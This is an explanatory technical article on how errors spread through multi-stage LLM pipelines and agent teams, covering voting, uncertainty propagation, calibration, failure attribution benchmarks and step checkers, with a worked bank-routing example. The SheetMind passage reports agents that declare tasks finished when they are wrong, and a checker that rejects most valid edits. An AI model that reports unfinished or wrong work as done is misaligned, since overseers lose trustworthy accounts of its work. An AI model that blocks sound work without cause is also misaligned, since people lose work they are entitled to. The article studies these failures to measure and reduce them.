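Mishra tested CHARM with GPT-4o on 1,500 runs that contained a planted error, such as a false document in place of the top search result, and on a separate set of clean runs.

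| Method | Planted errors detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 89.4% | 5.3% |
| Check of the retrieved documents | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| Check of the final answer only | 24.3% | 6.2% |
| Model reviews its own final answer | 12.8% | 14.5% |

The ranking fits Mishra's argument, but the exact figures deserve some caution. A detection by CHARM counted only if it came at most one stage after the error. A check of the final answer could rarely catch an error that soon, since most errors entered early, so the paper must have scored the methods by different rules. The paper also gives the number of clean runs as 500, although the four groups it lists add up to 600.

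Planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. When Mishra added misleading documents that closely resembled the correct source, detection on one test set fell from 91.2% to 84.1%. In a small trial on 50 runs that had failed without a planted error, CHARM flagged 38. Mishra judged that an early error had spread in 34 of those 38. In the 12 runs that CHARM missed, the error arose only in the final stage, so there was no later stage to compare.

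### A million steps without an error

Voting at every step can make very long chains reliable, even though they look hopeless under the pⁿ argument. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

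Each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

The software discarded any response that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and sampled a new one. The length limit helped because responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The researchers had first used a program that repaired badly formatted responses, but this left more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. A format error was therefore often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Constrained decoding would also have hidden this sign, because it forces every response into the correct format.

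The remaining responses counted as votes. The software kept drawing responses until one answer had *k* more votes than any other, and the researchers chose *k* = 3.

The chance that such a vote gives the right answer is easy to derive if there are only two candidates. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that votes are independent. A race that the right answer wins contains some number *w* of wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

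> pʷ⁺ᵏ · (1 − p)ʷ

Now swap every vote in that race. The wrong answer wins, and the probability becomes

> pʷ · (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ

The first is larger than the second by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, whatever *w* is. Every winning race has a mirror image of this kind, so the total chance that the right answer wins is larger than the total chance that it loses by the same factor. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

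> chance that one step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task of *s* steps that must all be right, this is raised to the power *s*:

> chance that the whole task is right = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If *p* is 0.99, then (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99. With *k* = 3, about one step in 970,000 is wrong after voting, so a million steps produce about one error on average, and the chance of no errors is 36%. With *k* = 4, about one step in 96 million is wrong, and the chance of no errors in a million steps rises to 99%.

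| Lead required (k) | Average calls per step | Chance that a vote is wrong | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

One extra call per step thus turns probable failure into near-certain success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only slightly larger votes. Meyerson and colleagues could use *k* = 3 because their model, GPT-4.1-mini, was more than 99% accurate per step. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

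The formula assumes that every step is equally easy, but step 10,241 was harder and took 18 votes to decide. In the two wrong answers the paper prints for it, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. The right answer still won, but a few such steps could make a run fail. If *p* were 0.6 on a single step, voting with *k* = 3 would get that step right only 77% of the time, so the whole run would succeed at most 77% of the time. If *p* were 0.4, raising *k* from 3 to 10 would lower the chance of getting the step right from 23% to under 2%.

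The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt can hold everything relevant to the next move, and the strategy allows only one right answer at each step, so the software can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. The steps are small and nearly all equally easy. Because the researchers knew every correct move, they could also estimate *p* on a sample of steps and choose *k* before paying for the full run.

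Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a given plan) from insight (finding one), and their experiment tested only execution. Voting is harder to apply to a research report or software, where good answers differ in wording and nobody knows the steps in advance. It also fails when most samples share a mistake. If stage 1 of the bank's chain answers "Cards" for the double-charge message more often than "Payments", a vote will confirm the error, however large a lead the bank requires.

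### What to do when the answers differ

A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which answer to use. The bank can pick one of the two answers with a tie-break, try again with the full label list, or pass the message to an employee.

The two earlier cases show how much each choice could improve accuracy. Both pathways are right 80% of the time, and the table gives the best possible accuracy over all messages, assuming a perfect tie-break and an employee who never makes mistakes.

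| Response to disagreement | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first pathway's answer | 80% | 80% |
| Pick the right answer whenever one of the two is right | 96% | 85% |
| Send the message to an employee | 99% | 90% |

When models share errors, even a perfect tie-break adds only five points, and real ones do worse. In a test of 15 models, Chen found that choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have added 4.4 points to the best single model's accuracy. A trained selector added about half a point. GPT-5-mini was shown each question and a description of every model's strengths, and it chose the same model every time.

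A larger model isn't necessarily a good tie-breaker either. Ding simulated a system that sent a question to a larger model whenever a smaller one's answers disagreed. Its best accuracy was 36%, while using GPT-4.1-mini for everything gave 40%, because the larger model was no better on these questions. The bank should therefore test a tie-breaker on messages that its own pathways disagree about, since a model's average accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

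Falling back to the full label list can produce an answer that neither pathway gave, so it avoids the limit on tie-breaks. This makes most sense when the chain has narrowed the choice. For example, if the chain answers "replacement card not working" and a direct call answers "duplicate charge", the software can rerun stage 2 with the customer's message and every issue type. The prompt should leave out both earlier answers because a wrong draft can strongly influence a second attempt.

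CHARM isolates its checker in a similar way. For serious warnings, it sends the original question and the disputed claim to a different model, which has its own collection of documents and is not given the first model's intermediate work. In Mishra's tests, this resolved 95.2% of the errors it handled but took about twice the computation. Searching for new documents resolved 88.4% and took less computation. When an error appears late in a run, CHARM can also return to the last stage that looked sound and continue from there.

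Referring a message to an employee is safest when the action is hard to reverse or the fallback is still unclear. The employees' workload depends on how often the pathways disagree, which was 35% of messages in the first case and 15% in the second. To reduce it, the bank could refer a message only if the two answers lead to different actions. For example, a message labeled "duplicate charge" by one pathway and "unknown payment" by the other wouldn't need referral if both labels end in a refund.

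Employees should also review a random sample of the messages on which the pathways agree. In the second case, both pathways give the same wrong answer to 10% of all messages, and reviewing only the disagreements would never catch these errors.

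## Passing on uncertainty instead of a single answer

Stage 1 of the bank's chain passes on one word. If it answers "Cards", stage 2 receives the same word whether the model gave Cards a probability of 50% or 99%. Stage 1 doesn't pass on the other possible departments or their probabilities.

Suppose that for one message the model gives Cards 50%, Payments 30% and Accounts 20%, and the bank must decide whether to refund a charge. A refund is right 40% of the time if the case belongs to Cards, 95% if it belongs to Payments and 70% if it belongs to Accounts. A chain that passes on only the most likely department uses the 40% and rejects the refund. A chain that weights every department by its probability finds a 62.5% chance that a refund is right and approves it.

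| Department | Probability | Chance that a refund is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Payments | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Accounts | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.625 |

If *x* is the message, *z* the intermediate label and *y* the final answer, the general rule is

> P(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) · P(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible label *z*. The rule is exact if each message has exactly one correct department and the probabilities are accurate.

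The sum changes the decision only if stage 1's answer is in real doubt and the right action depends on the department. If Cards becomes more likely and the other two departments shrink in proportion, the probability that a refund is right falls below 50% once Cards passes 78%. If a refund were 95% likely to be right under every department, doubt about the department would not change the decision.

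Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, applied this idea to a two-step pipeline. One program labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and a parser then works out which word depends on which. The parser normally receives only the most likely labels, but Bunescu also gave it the alternatives, each weighted by its probability. His method averages the parser's scores instead of its probabilities, but the principle is the same. A sentence has too many possible labelings to list, so Bunescu dropped unlikely labels and treated some labels as independent of each other.

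The share of words that the parser attached correctly rose only from 88.51% to 88.70%. The first program already labeled 96.25% of words correctly, so there was little to gain. Bunescu reports that the method helps more when the early stages are less accurate.

### Approximating the sum

The bank could calculate the sum by running the later stages once for each department and weighting the results. With three departments, this triples the number of calls after stage 1. This soon becomes impractical in a longer chain, since five successive three-way choices produce 243 paths.

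Another method is to put the candidates and their scores into the next prompt, such as "Cards 50%, Payments 30%, Accounts 20%". This takes only one call, but the model may not weigh the candidates as the formula does. A conformal label set also keeps several candidates, but it omits their scores, so the next stage cannot distinguish a department scored at 50% from one scored at 20%.

The software can sample whole chains instead of listing every path. It draws a department at random according to the probabilities, runs the rest of the chain, and repeats. Finkel, Manning and Ng used sampling in language-processing pipelines in 2006. According to Bunescu, they treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a model of how each stage's output depends on the others, and sampled from it to find the most likely final output.

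In the bank example, the share of runs that end in a refund approaches 62.5%, but only if the later stages also sample their answers in proportion to their probabilities. If they always give their most likely answer, every Cards run rejects the refund and every other run grants it, so the share is 50%. Small samples are also unreliable when the decision is close. At 62.5%, a majority of five runs would end in a refund 72% of the time, a majority of 21 runs about 88%, and a majority of 101 runs more than 99%.

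Repeated runs must stop before any action takes effect. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment, so a second run no longer measures the same thing.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial paths at each stage and drops the rest. Read and colleagues describe it as one of several compromises between following a single path and trying every path. With 20 yes-or-no labels, there are more than a million paths.

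However, beam search usually looks for the single most likely path, which may not end in the most likely answer. In the bank example, the most likely path is "Cards, no refund", at 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, just ahead of "Payments, refund" at 28.5%, so even a search of every path would reject the refund. Choosing the single most likely path makes sense when every label must be correct, for instance because the bank also needs the right department on file. If only the action matters, the software should add up the surviving paths that end in the same action. If only Cards and Payments are kept, the refund has 48.5% and no refund has 31.5%, so the refund gets 60.6% of the remaining probability, close to the full result.

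### When to abstain

A 62.5% chance of being right may not be good enough to act on. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that Chow proposed in 1970 for deciding when to abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and abstaining cost *λ*. An answer that is right with probability *p* costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should answer only if

> p ≥ 1 − λ

If referring a message to an employee costs a quarter as much as a wrong action, the threshold is 75% and the bank should refer this message. If it costs 40% as much, the threshold is 60% and the bank should pay the refund.

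Employees also make mistakes, so a more complete rule adds the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of asking. If asking costs 0.25 and the employee gets 10% of such messages wrong, a referral costs 0.35 in total, slightly less than the 0.375 expected from refunding automatically. If the employee gets 15% wrong, a referral costs 0.40 and the automatic refund is better.

The bank should apply the threshold to the combined probability of the action. A threshold on stage 1 alone would hold up messages even when the action is the same for every department, while one on stage 3 alone would not account for doubt about the department. The check must also come before the action, and it can be looser for actions that are easy to undo. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. Both runs may be equally likely to fail, but stopping in time is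 worth much more in the second.

### UProp: a step's own uncertainty and what it inherits

An agent that writes commands or search queries has no short list of intermediate outputs to sum over. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, estimate how uncertain such an agent's decisions are and how much of that uncertainty comes from earlier steps. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. For the decision *y*ₜ at step *t*,

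> H(yₜ|x) = H(yₜ|y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁|x)

The first term is the step's own uncertainty, which remains even when the earlier decisions are known. The second, called mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from earlier decisions that could have gone differently. In the bank example, the refund decision has 0.95 bits of uncertainty. On average, 0.75 bits would remain if the bank knew the right department, so about 0.2 bits come from stage 1.

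Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every combination of earlier decisions, so UProp samples 10 runs instead. At each step, the model proposes 10 decisions, and the software follows one of them to the next step. UProp estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the proposals at earlier steps differ in wording. If the 10 proposals at a step are nearly identical, later steps inherit little uncertainty from that step.

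With this shortcut, the later decision cancels out of the final formula, so the estimate depends only on how varied the earlier proposals were, not on whether that variation affected the later decision. If a refund were equally likely to be right under every department, the true inherited uncertainty would be zero, but UProp's estimate would still be positive.

Duan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on Linux tasks from AgentBench and on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The models had access to Wikipedia for StrategyQA. The researchers compared UProp with seven measures designed for single answers, which they averaged over the steps. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a wrong result gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5.

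UProp averaged 0.771 on the Linux tasks and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.748 and 0.593 for the best of the other measures, though it did not score highest for every model. Leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered its score on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, and leaving out each step's own uncertainty lowered it by 0.011 to 0.074. Inherited uncertainty therefore seems useful, but a measure that averages 0.628 on StrategyQA is a weak basis for deciding which answers to reject.

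### PropUQ-MAS: risk in a network of agents

A chain can also branch, with one stage receiving the outputs of several others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, published in August 2026, represent such a system as a graph and calculate a risk of error for each output as soon as it appears. Let *u* be the risk that a stage makes a mistake of its own, *r*ₚ the total risk of an earlier output *p*, and *α*ₚ the chance that the stage accepts *p* if it is wrong. The output is right only if the stage makes no mistake of its own and accepts no wrong input. If all these events are independent, the total risk is

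> r = 1 − (1 − u) · Π (1 − αₚ · rₚ)

where Π means multiplying over all the inputs. The software gets *u* from the probability of the model's text or by asking the model how sure it is. It also asks the model how far it relied on each input, and uses the answer as *α*ₚ.

In a simple chain where every stage accepts everything it receives, this reduces to the compounding formula. If each stage has a 5% risk of introducing its own error but accepts only half of the errors it receives, the total risk levels off at about 9.5% as the chain grows.

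The paper's example shows how a stage can be confident because it accepted a wrong input. Four painters work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each of them works. Three-eighths of a day is 9 hours, so the answer is 21 × 9 = 189. One agent got this right, but two others divided it by four and answered 47.25. The summarizer, a fourth agent, adopted the wrong answer and estimated its own risk of error at only 10%.

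| Input to the summarizer | Risk of error | Acceptance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (47.25) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Second agent (47.25) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Third agent (189) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The formula gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985, which raises the risk from 10% to 46.9%.

Liu and colleagues tested systems of four agents in three arrangements, using Gemma-3-12B and three sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were school arithmetic, medical exam questions and short Python programs. Each baseline used only the last agent's uncertainty. For final answers, PropUQ-MAS raised AUROC by a median of 7.3%. It also raised, by a median of 41.4%, a score that measures how well accuracy improves when the system rejects its most uncertain outputs. The second figure looks larger partly because some baselines were close to zero. But when the method used text probabilities with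 Qwen3-14B in a sequential chain, AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.677 on arithmetic and from 0.690 to 0.655 on programming.

The table compares methods on medical questions answered by a sequential chain of Qwen3-8B agents. The MATU method compares repeated runs of the whole system.

| Method | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Text probability alone | 0.754 | 1.1 |
| Text probability with PropUQ-MAS | 0.842 | 1.3 |
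| Stated confidence alone | 0.600 | 4.1 |
| Stated confidence with PropUQ-MAS | 0.791 | 4.3 |
| UProp | 0.650 | 11.3 |
| MATU | 0.718 | 41.4 |

PropUQ-MAS did best and added only 0.2 seconds. UProp did worse than plain text probability, but this result comes from one model on one task, and UProp was designed for a single agent.

Most of the gain seems to come from including the earlier stages' uncertainty at all. When Liu and colleagues set every acceptance score to 1, the 0.791 in the table fell only to 0.785. The scores do still predict whether an agent will repeat an error. When an input was wrong, the receiving agent repeated the error 5% of the time if its acceptance score was lowest and 97% if it was highest.

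The calculated risk is more useful for ranking outputs than as a literal probability. Because each accepted input can only add risk, an agent that receives the same right answer from ten others is assigned a higher risk than one that receives it from only one. The formula also assumes errors are independent, although two agents in the painter example made the same mistake. The tests measured only ranking, so the bank should not compare a figure like 46.9% directly with Chow's threshold.

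### Whether confidence tracks correctness

All these methods rely on confidence scores that may be wrong. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Calibrating each stage does not calibrate the chain. Lin and colleagues show this with two stages that are both right when a coin lands heads and both wrong when it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is calibrated for each stage, but multiplying the two gives 25%, even though the chain is right half the time. The correct calculation multiplies each stage's chance of success *given that all earlier stages succeeded*.

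To measure the effect of both problems, the researchers had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions. In one set of arithmetic chains, the model's stated confidences multiplied to an average of 84.0%, but it answered all four questions correctly in only 42.0% of chains. Multiplying its actual accuracies on the individual questions gave 37.2%. Overconfidence inflated the estimate by 46.8 percentage points, and correlation between the errors offset 4.8 of those points. In this test, correcting the confidence of the individual steps would have improved the estimate far more than modeling the correlation.

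The questions in those chains did not depend on each other, so errors had little chance to spread. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested two models on ALFWorld's household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. They measured how strongly success at a step correlated with having made no earlier errors. They repeated each game several times so that differences in difficulty between games could not explain the correlation.

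How strongly step errors were correlated depended on what counted as a correct step. When a step only had to avoid moving away from the goal, the correlation was 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.021 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the second figure was not clearly above zero. When each step had to make progress, the correlations were 0.395 and 0.265. Even with the lenient definition, Qwen had a 62.2% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, compared with 49.0% from multiplying the accuracy of each step. Differences between games may account for part of that gap.

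The models also stated how confident they were in each action and how likely they were to finish the task.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Confidence in the first wrong action | 86% | 84% |
| Tasks completed after an error | 10% | 8% |
| Forecast of success, steps 1–10 | 12 points too low | 30 points too high |
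| Forecast of success, steps 41–50 | 42 points too high | 83 points too high |
| AUROC of the forecast | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of a forecast from the step number alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

An abstention threshold of 80% would have let the average first error through. In about 60% of runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been, but usually ran out of steps before finishing. The forecasts were most inflated near the end, when a run still going has probably gone wrong. Counting steps predicted failure much better than asking the model, and Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing.

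On 300 questions that required looking up several facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% vs. 65.7%) but worse calibrated. The average gap between its forecasts and its actual success rate was about twice as large. Gemini's forecasts still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the step number did, so stated confidence can be useful, but it has to be tested on the task at hand.

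Labeled examples can correct the average level of confidence. With Qwen2.5-32B, 25 labeled runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of trials, and 200 did so almost every time. The labeled runs did not make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After correction, Llama's forecasts on the household tasks were almost perfectly calibrated, but only because they had become nearly the same for every run.

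The bank can check stage 1 by collecting messages that the model rates as about 50% likely to belong in Cards and counting how many do. If the true share is 80%, the chance that the refund is right falls from 62.5% to 49%, and the chain that simply followed "Cards" would have made the better decision.

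## Finding the stage at fault and repairing the chain

The bank can use a low confidence score to tell that a run has probably failed, but not which stage to fix. When the customer with the double charge gets a new card, the failure becomes visible at stage 3, but the mistake happened at stage 1.

### First, decisive and visible errors

Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined its target as the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, let τ be the original run, and let τₜ be the same run with step *t* corrected. Then

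> decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films common to two top-ten lists.

| Step | What happened | Sound, given its input? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | An agent retrieved a table of film rankings | Yes |
| 16 | Another agent compared the two lists and left out *Demon Slayer* | No |
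| 19 | The team answered that the lists share five films | Yes |

The table ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth domestically and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but at step 16 the agent counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten. The right answer was six. Step 19 correctly reported the comparison it received, so its answer followed from its input but was still wrong. The error at step 16 was both the first and the decisive one.

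In other runs, a later error is the decisive one. Suppose the bank's stage 1 answers "Cards", and stage 3 has a separate fault that makes it send a new card even for a duplicate charge. Correcting stage 1 and rerunning the rest gives the right issue type, but the customer still gets a card. Only correcting stage 3's output produces a refund, so stage 3 made the decisive error. The bank still has to fix both stages, because even with a better prompt, stage 3 would receive "replacement card not working".

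Other definitions place the fault at a different stage. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, labeled the first logical error in each piece of reasoning, even if the final answer was right. By that standard, stage 1 is at fault. Zhang and colleagues' wording also points to stage 1, because they assume that every step after the corrected one is also right. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue by itself after the correction, which points to stage 3. Despite this difference, Zhang's and Liao's papers use the same set of human labels.

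### Replaying a run with one step corrected

In a replay test, the developer corrects one step's output, leaves the earlier steps unchanged and reruns the later ones, as the dashboard researchers did with the true chart.

One replay is rarely enough, because the model's output varies between runs. Suppose the rest of the chain succeeds in 80% of runs with a correction and 30% without it. If the developer runs each version once, the corrected version succeeds and the uncorrected one fails only 56% of the time. With ten runs of each, the corrected version has more successes about 99% of the time. The developer needs the uncorrected runs because the original failure may have been bad luck.

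The cost rises quickly with length. Correcting each of *n* stages in turn and rerunning everything after it takes

> (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 calls

The bank's chain needs three calls, but a chain of 30 stages needs 435, or 4,350 with ten repeats. If each stage depends only on the output just before it, the developer can save calls by correcting the middle stage's output first. If the run then succeeds, the decisive error is at that stage or earlier. Otherwise, it is later. Halving the range this way locates the error among 30 stages in about five tests, each with repeats. This shortcut can fail if a later stage also reads an earlier, uncorrected output.

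A replay also requires someone who knows the correct output, and a safe copy of anything the chain can change. Liao and colleagues cite the resources needed for repeated runs as a drawback of replay methods, and instead have a language model estimate what effect a correction would have had.

### Attribution from the log

Zhang and colleagues created the standard benchmark for this approach, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that require web searches and other tools. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and labeling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

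The researchers had a language model search a log for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, judged each step in order until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues compared these methods with newer ones on all 184 logs. The table shows their results with the model GLM-5.2. ErrorProbe looks for suspicious steps by working backward from the visible failure.

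| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA was much better at finding the exact step at fault, but reading the whole log once was almost as good at getting within three steps. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single reading was slightly better on that measure (72.8% against 69.0%). A developer who plans to read that part of the log anyway may not need DeFA, which averaged almost nine model calls per log. DeFA also struggled with long logs, finding the exact step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

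Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, also dates from October 2026. With GPT-4o, it found the right agent in 66.7% and the exact step in 50.0% of the 126 logs from automatically assembled teams. For the 58 logs from a hand-built system, the figures were 74.1% and 32.8%. Over all 184 logs, that works out to 69.0% and 44.6%. These are below DeFA's best results, but the underlying models differ, so this comparison can't show which method is better.

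Better models also account for some of the progress since 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When logs with a simple prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the shorter logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the longer ones. Judging by the percentages, the researchers used only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for the full benchmark.

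All these scores measure agreement with experts, who judged what a correction would have done without replaying the runs. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so some answers scored as misses may be reasonable. A match also does not prove that correcting the step would have saved the run.

Who&When Pro avoids part of this problem by planting errors at known steps. On 300 of its text logs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time, and reading the whole log at once found it 69.7% of the time. The simple method's large improvement suggests that planted errors are easier to locate, although the logs also differ in other ways.

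Imperfect attribution can still be useful. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to a system that uses an agent's past runs to rewrite the agent's instructions. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with DeFA than with the system's original method of analyzing failures.

### What a dependency graph adds

A log lists steps in order, but a step may depend on a much earlier step and not on the one just before it. In a dependency graph, an arrow runs from each step to the later steps that use its output. In the film example, the arrows run from step 12 to 16 to 19. Someone who starts from the wrong count can follow the arrows back and check each step's output against its input.

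DeFA builds its graph from two kinds of arrows. Some follow from how the system works, such as the arrow from a search request to its result. A language model infers the others from content, for example when a calculation uses a number from an earlier page. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces each problem's source and effects, and chooses the decisive one.

Deng and colleagues tested whether information about how errors spread between steps helps identify the step at fault. When they removed this information but kept the same list of suspicious steps, accuracy for the exact step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The list also limits the method, because it contained the step at fault in only 83.2% of logs.

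EMFA works backward from the visible failure and separates steps that introduced an error from steps that passed it on. It also looks for loops where agents repeat the same attempt without progress, since such a failure may have no single wrong fact to trace. Without the search for loops, its accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the automatically assembled teams.

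The bank's prompt templates already specify which output goes into which prompt, so its software can record the graph and skip the hardest part of these methods, which is having a model infer it.

### How checkers go wrong

A checker may mark a correct step as wrong because it expects an earlier error to have spread. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) had 24 vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, judge each step of 1,645 answers to questions about images. An error in one step raised the likelihood of errors in later steps far more in the models' judgments than in human labels.

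In a further test, the researchers inserted an error into the middle of otherwise correct reasoning. The models rejected significantly more steps, especially those after the error, even though those steps did not depend on it. But overall, the models marked fewer steps as wrong than people did. They can therefore miss the original error in one answer and reject correct steps in another.

A checker can also cause a series of false alarms by misjudging a true statement. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, which checks facts against web pages and logic with a mathematical solver. In one case, the reasoning correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The tool found a web page with a related but different claim, treated it as a refutation, and flagged 18 steps in a row.

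In the researchers' test on 13 pieces of reasoning, the tool found 80.1% of the real errors on average, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Of the false alarms, 44.48% were steps it had wrongly marked as affected by an earlier error. Its display still makes cascades easier to investigate, because it marks a step that rests on a doubtful premise differently from a step that is itself wrong. A user can then check the premise once instead of checking all 18 steps.

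The wording of the checker's question can cause a different kind of false alarm. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SheetMind*, tested a system in which one agent edits a spreadsheet and another checks each edit. At first, they asked the checker whether the spreadsheet satisfied the whole subtask. It rejected the edit in 76% of 571 verdicts, often because later steps were unfinished. In 95% of these rejections, the edit had run without an error message, though it could still have been wrong.

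| | No checker | Checker judges the subtask | Checker judges the latest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative verdicts | – | 76% | 4% |
| Edits that repeated the previous one | 12% | 32% | 2% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers asked only whether the latest edit had achieved its own purpose. They also kept rejected edits in the history and accepted any edit after two rejections, so the new question may not explain the whole improvement.

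On 221 tasks with GPT-5-mini, the revised checker raised the share done correctly from 55.2% to 59.7%. But the share that the system reported as finished but got wrong did not fall (33.0% without the checker, 35.3% with it). The gain came from failures that were already visible, such as runs that never ended, rather than from the plausible wrong results that would worry a bank more.

### Finding a mistake and correcting it

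Older models were better at correcting mistakes than at finding them. In 2023, Tyen and colleagues tested five models on 2,186 pieces of reasoning about simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or recognized that there was none, in only 52.87% of cases. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly with one another on the four tasks they labeled. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it continue from there, accuracy improved on all five tasks.

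Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with images. Their score was the share of wrong answers that a model fixed minus the share of right answers that it spoiled. GPT-4o scored 76.2 points with human criticism of its reasoning and 28.8 with its own. The human critics explained each error, which may sometimes have nearly given away the answer. A form of re-grounding, in which the model checked each claim against the image again before criticizing the reasoning, raised the self-criticism score to 34.9.

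Models miss their own mistakes partly because of how those mistakes are labeled. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. They then presented exactly the same claim as a user message, tool output or a note from memory, and asked the model to check its reasoning. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each.

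In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, rejected 53.3% of the false arithmetic claims in its own reasoning and 93.3% of those in a memory note. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone does not explain the effect.

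The final answers did not improve significantly, because the models had often calculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Relabeling a claim can therefore expose an error, but it has not been proven to fix the answer. It could still help the bank, whose software can act on an explicit correction.

The benefit can disappear if the prompt instructs the model to trust its input. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from a memory note 3.3% of the time on arithmetic problems it had already solved. The rate rose to 70% when the researchers told the model to treat the note as true and not verify it. The bank's stage 2 prompt could therefore include "An earlier step suggested Cards. Check this against the message."

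### Checks between stages

A check after each stage can catch a mistake before the next stage builds on it. Let *a* be the stage's accuracy, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects, and *f* the share of right outputs that it rejects by mistake. If the software reruns the stage until the checker accepts an output, and every attempt is independent, then

> accuracy after checking = a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d))

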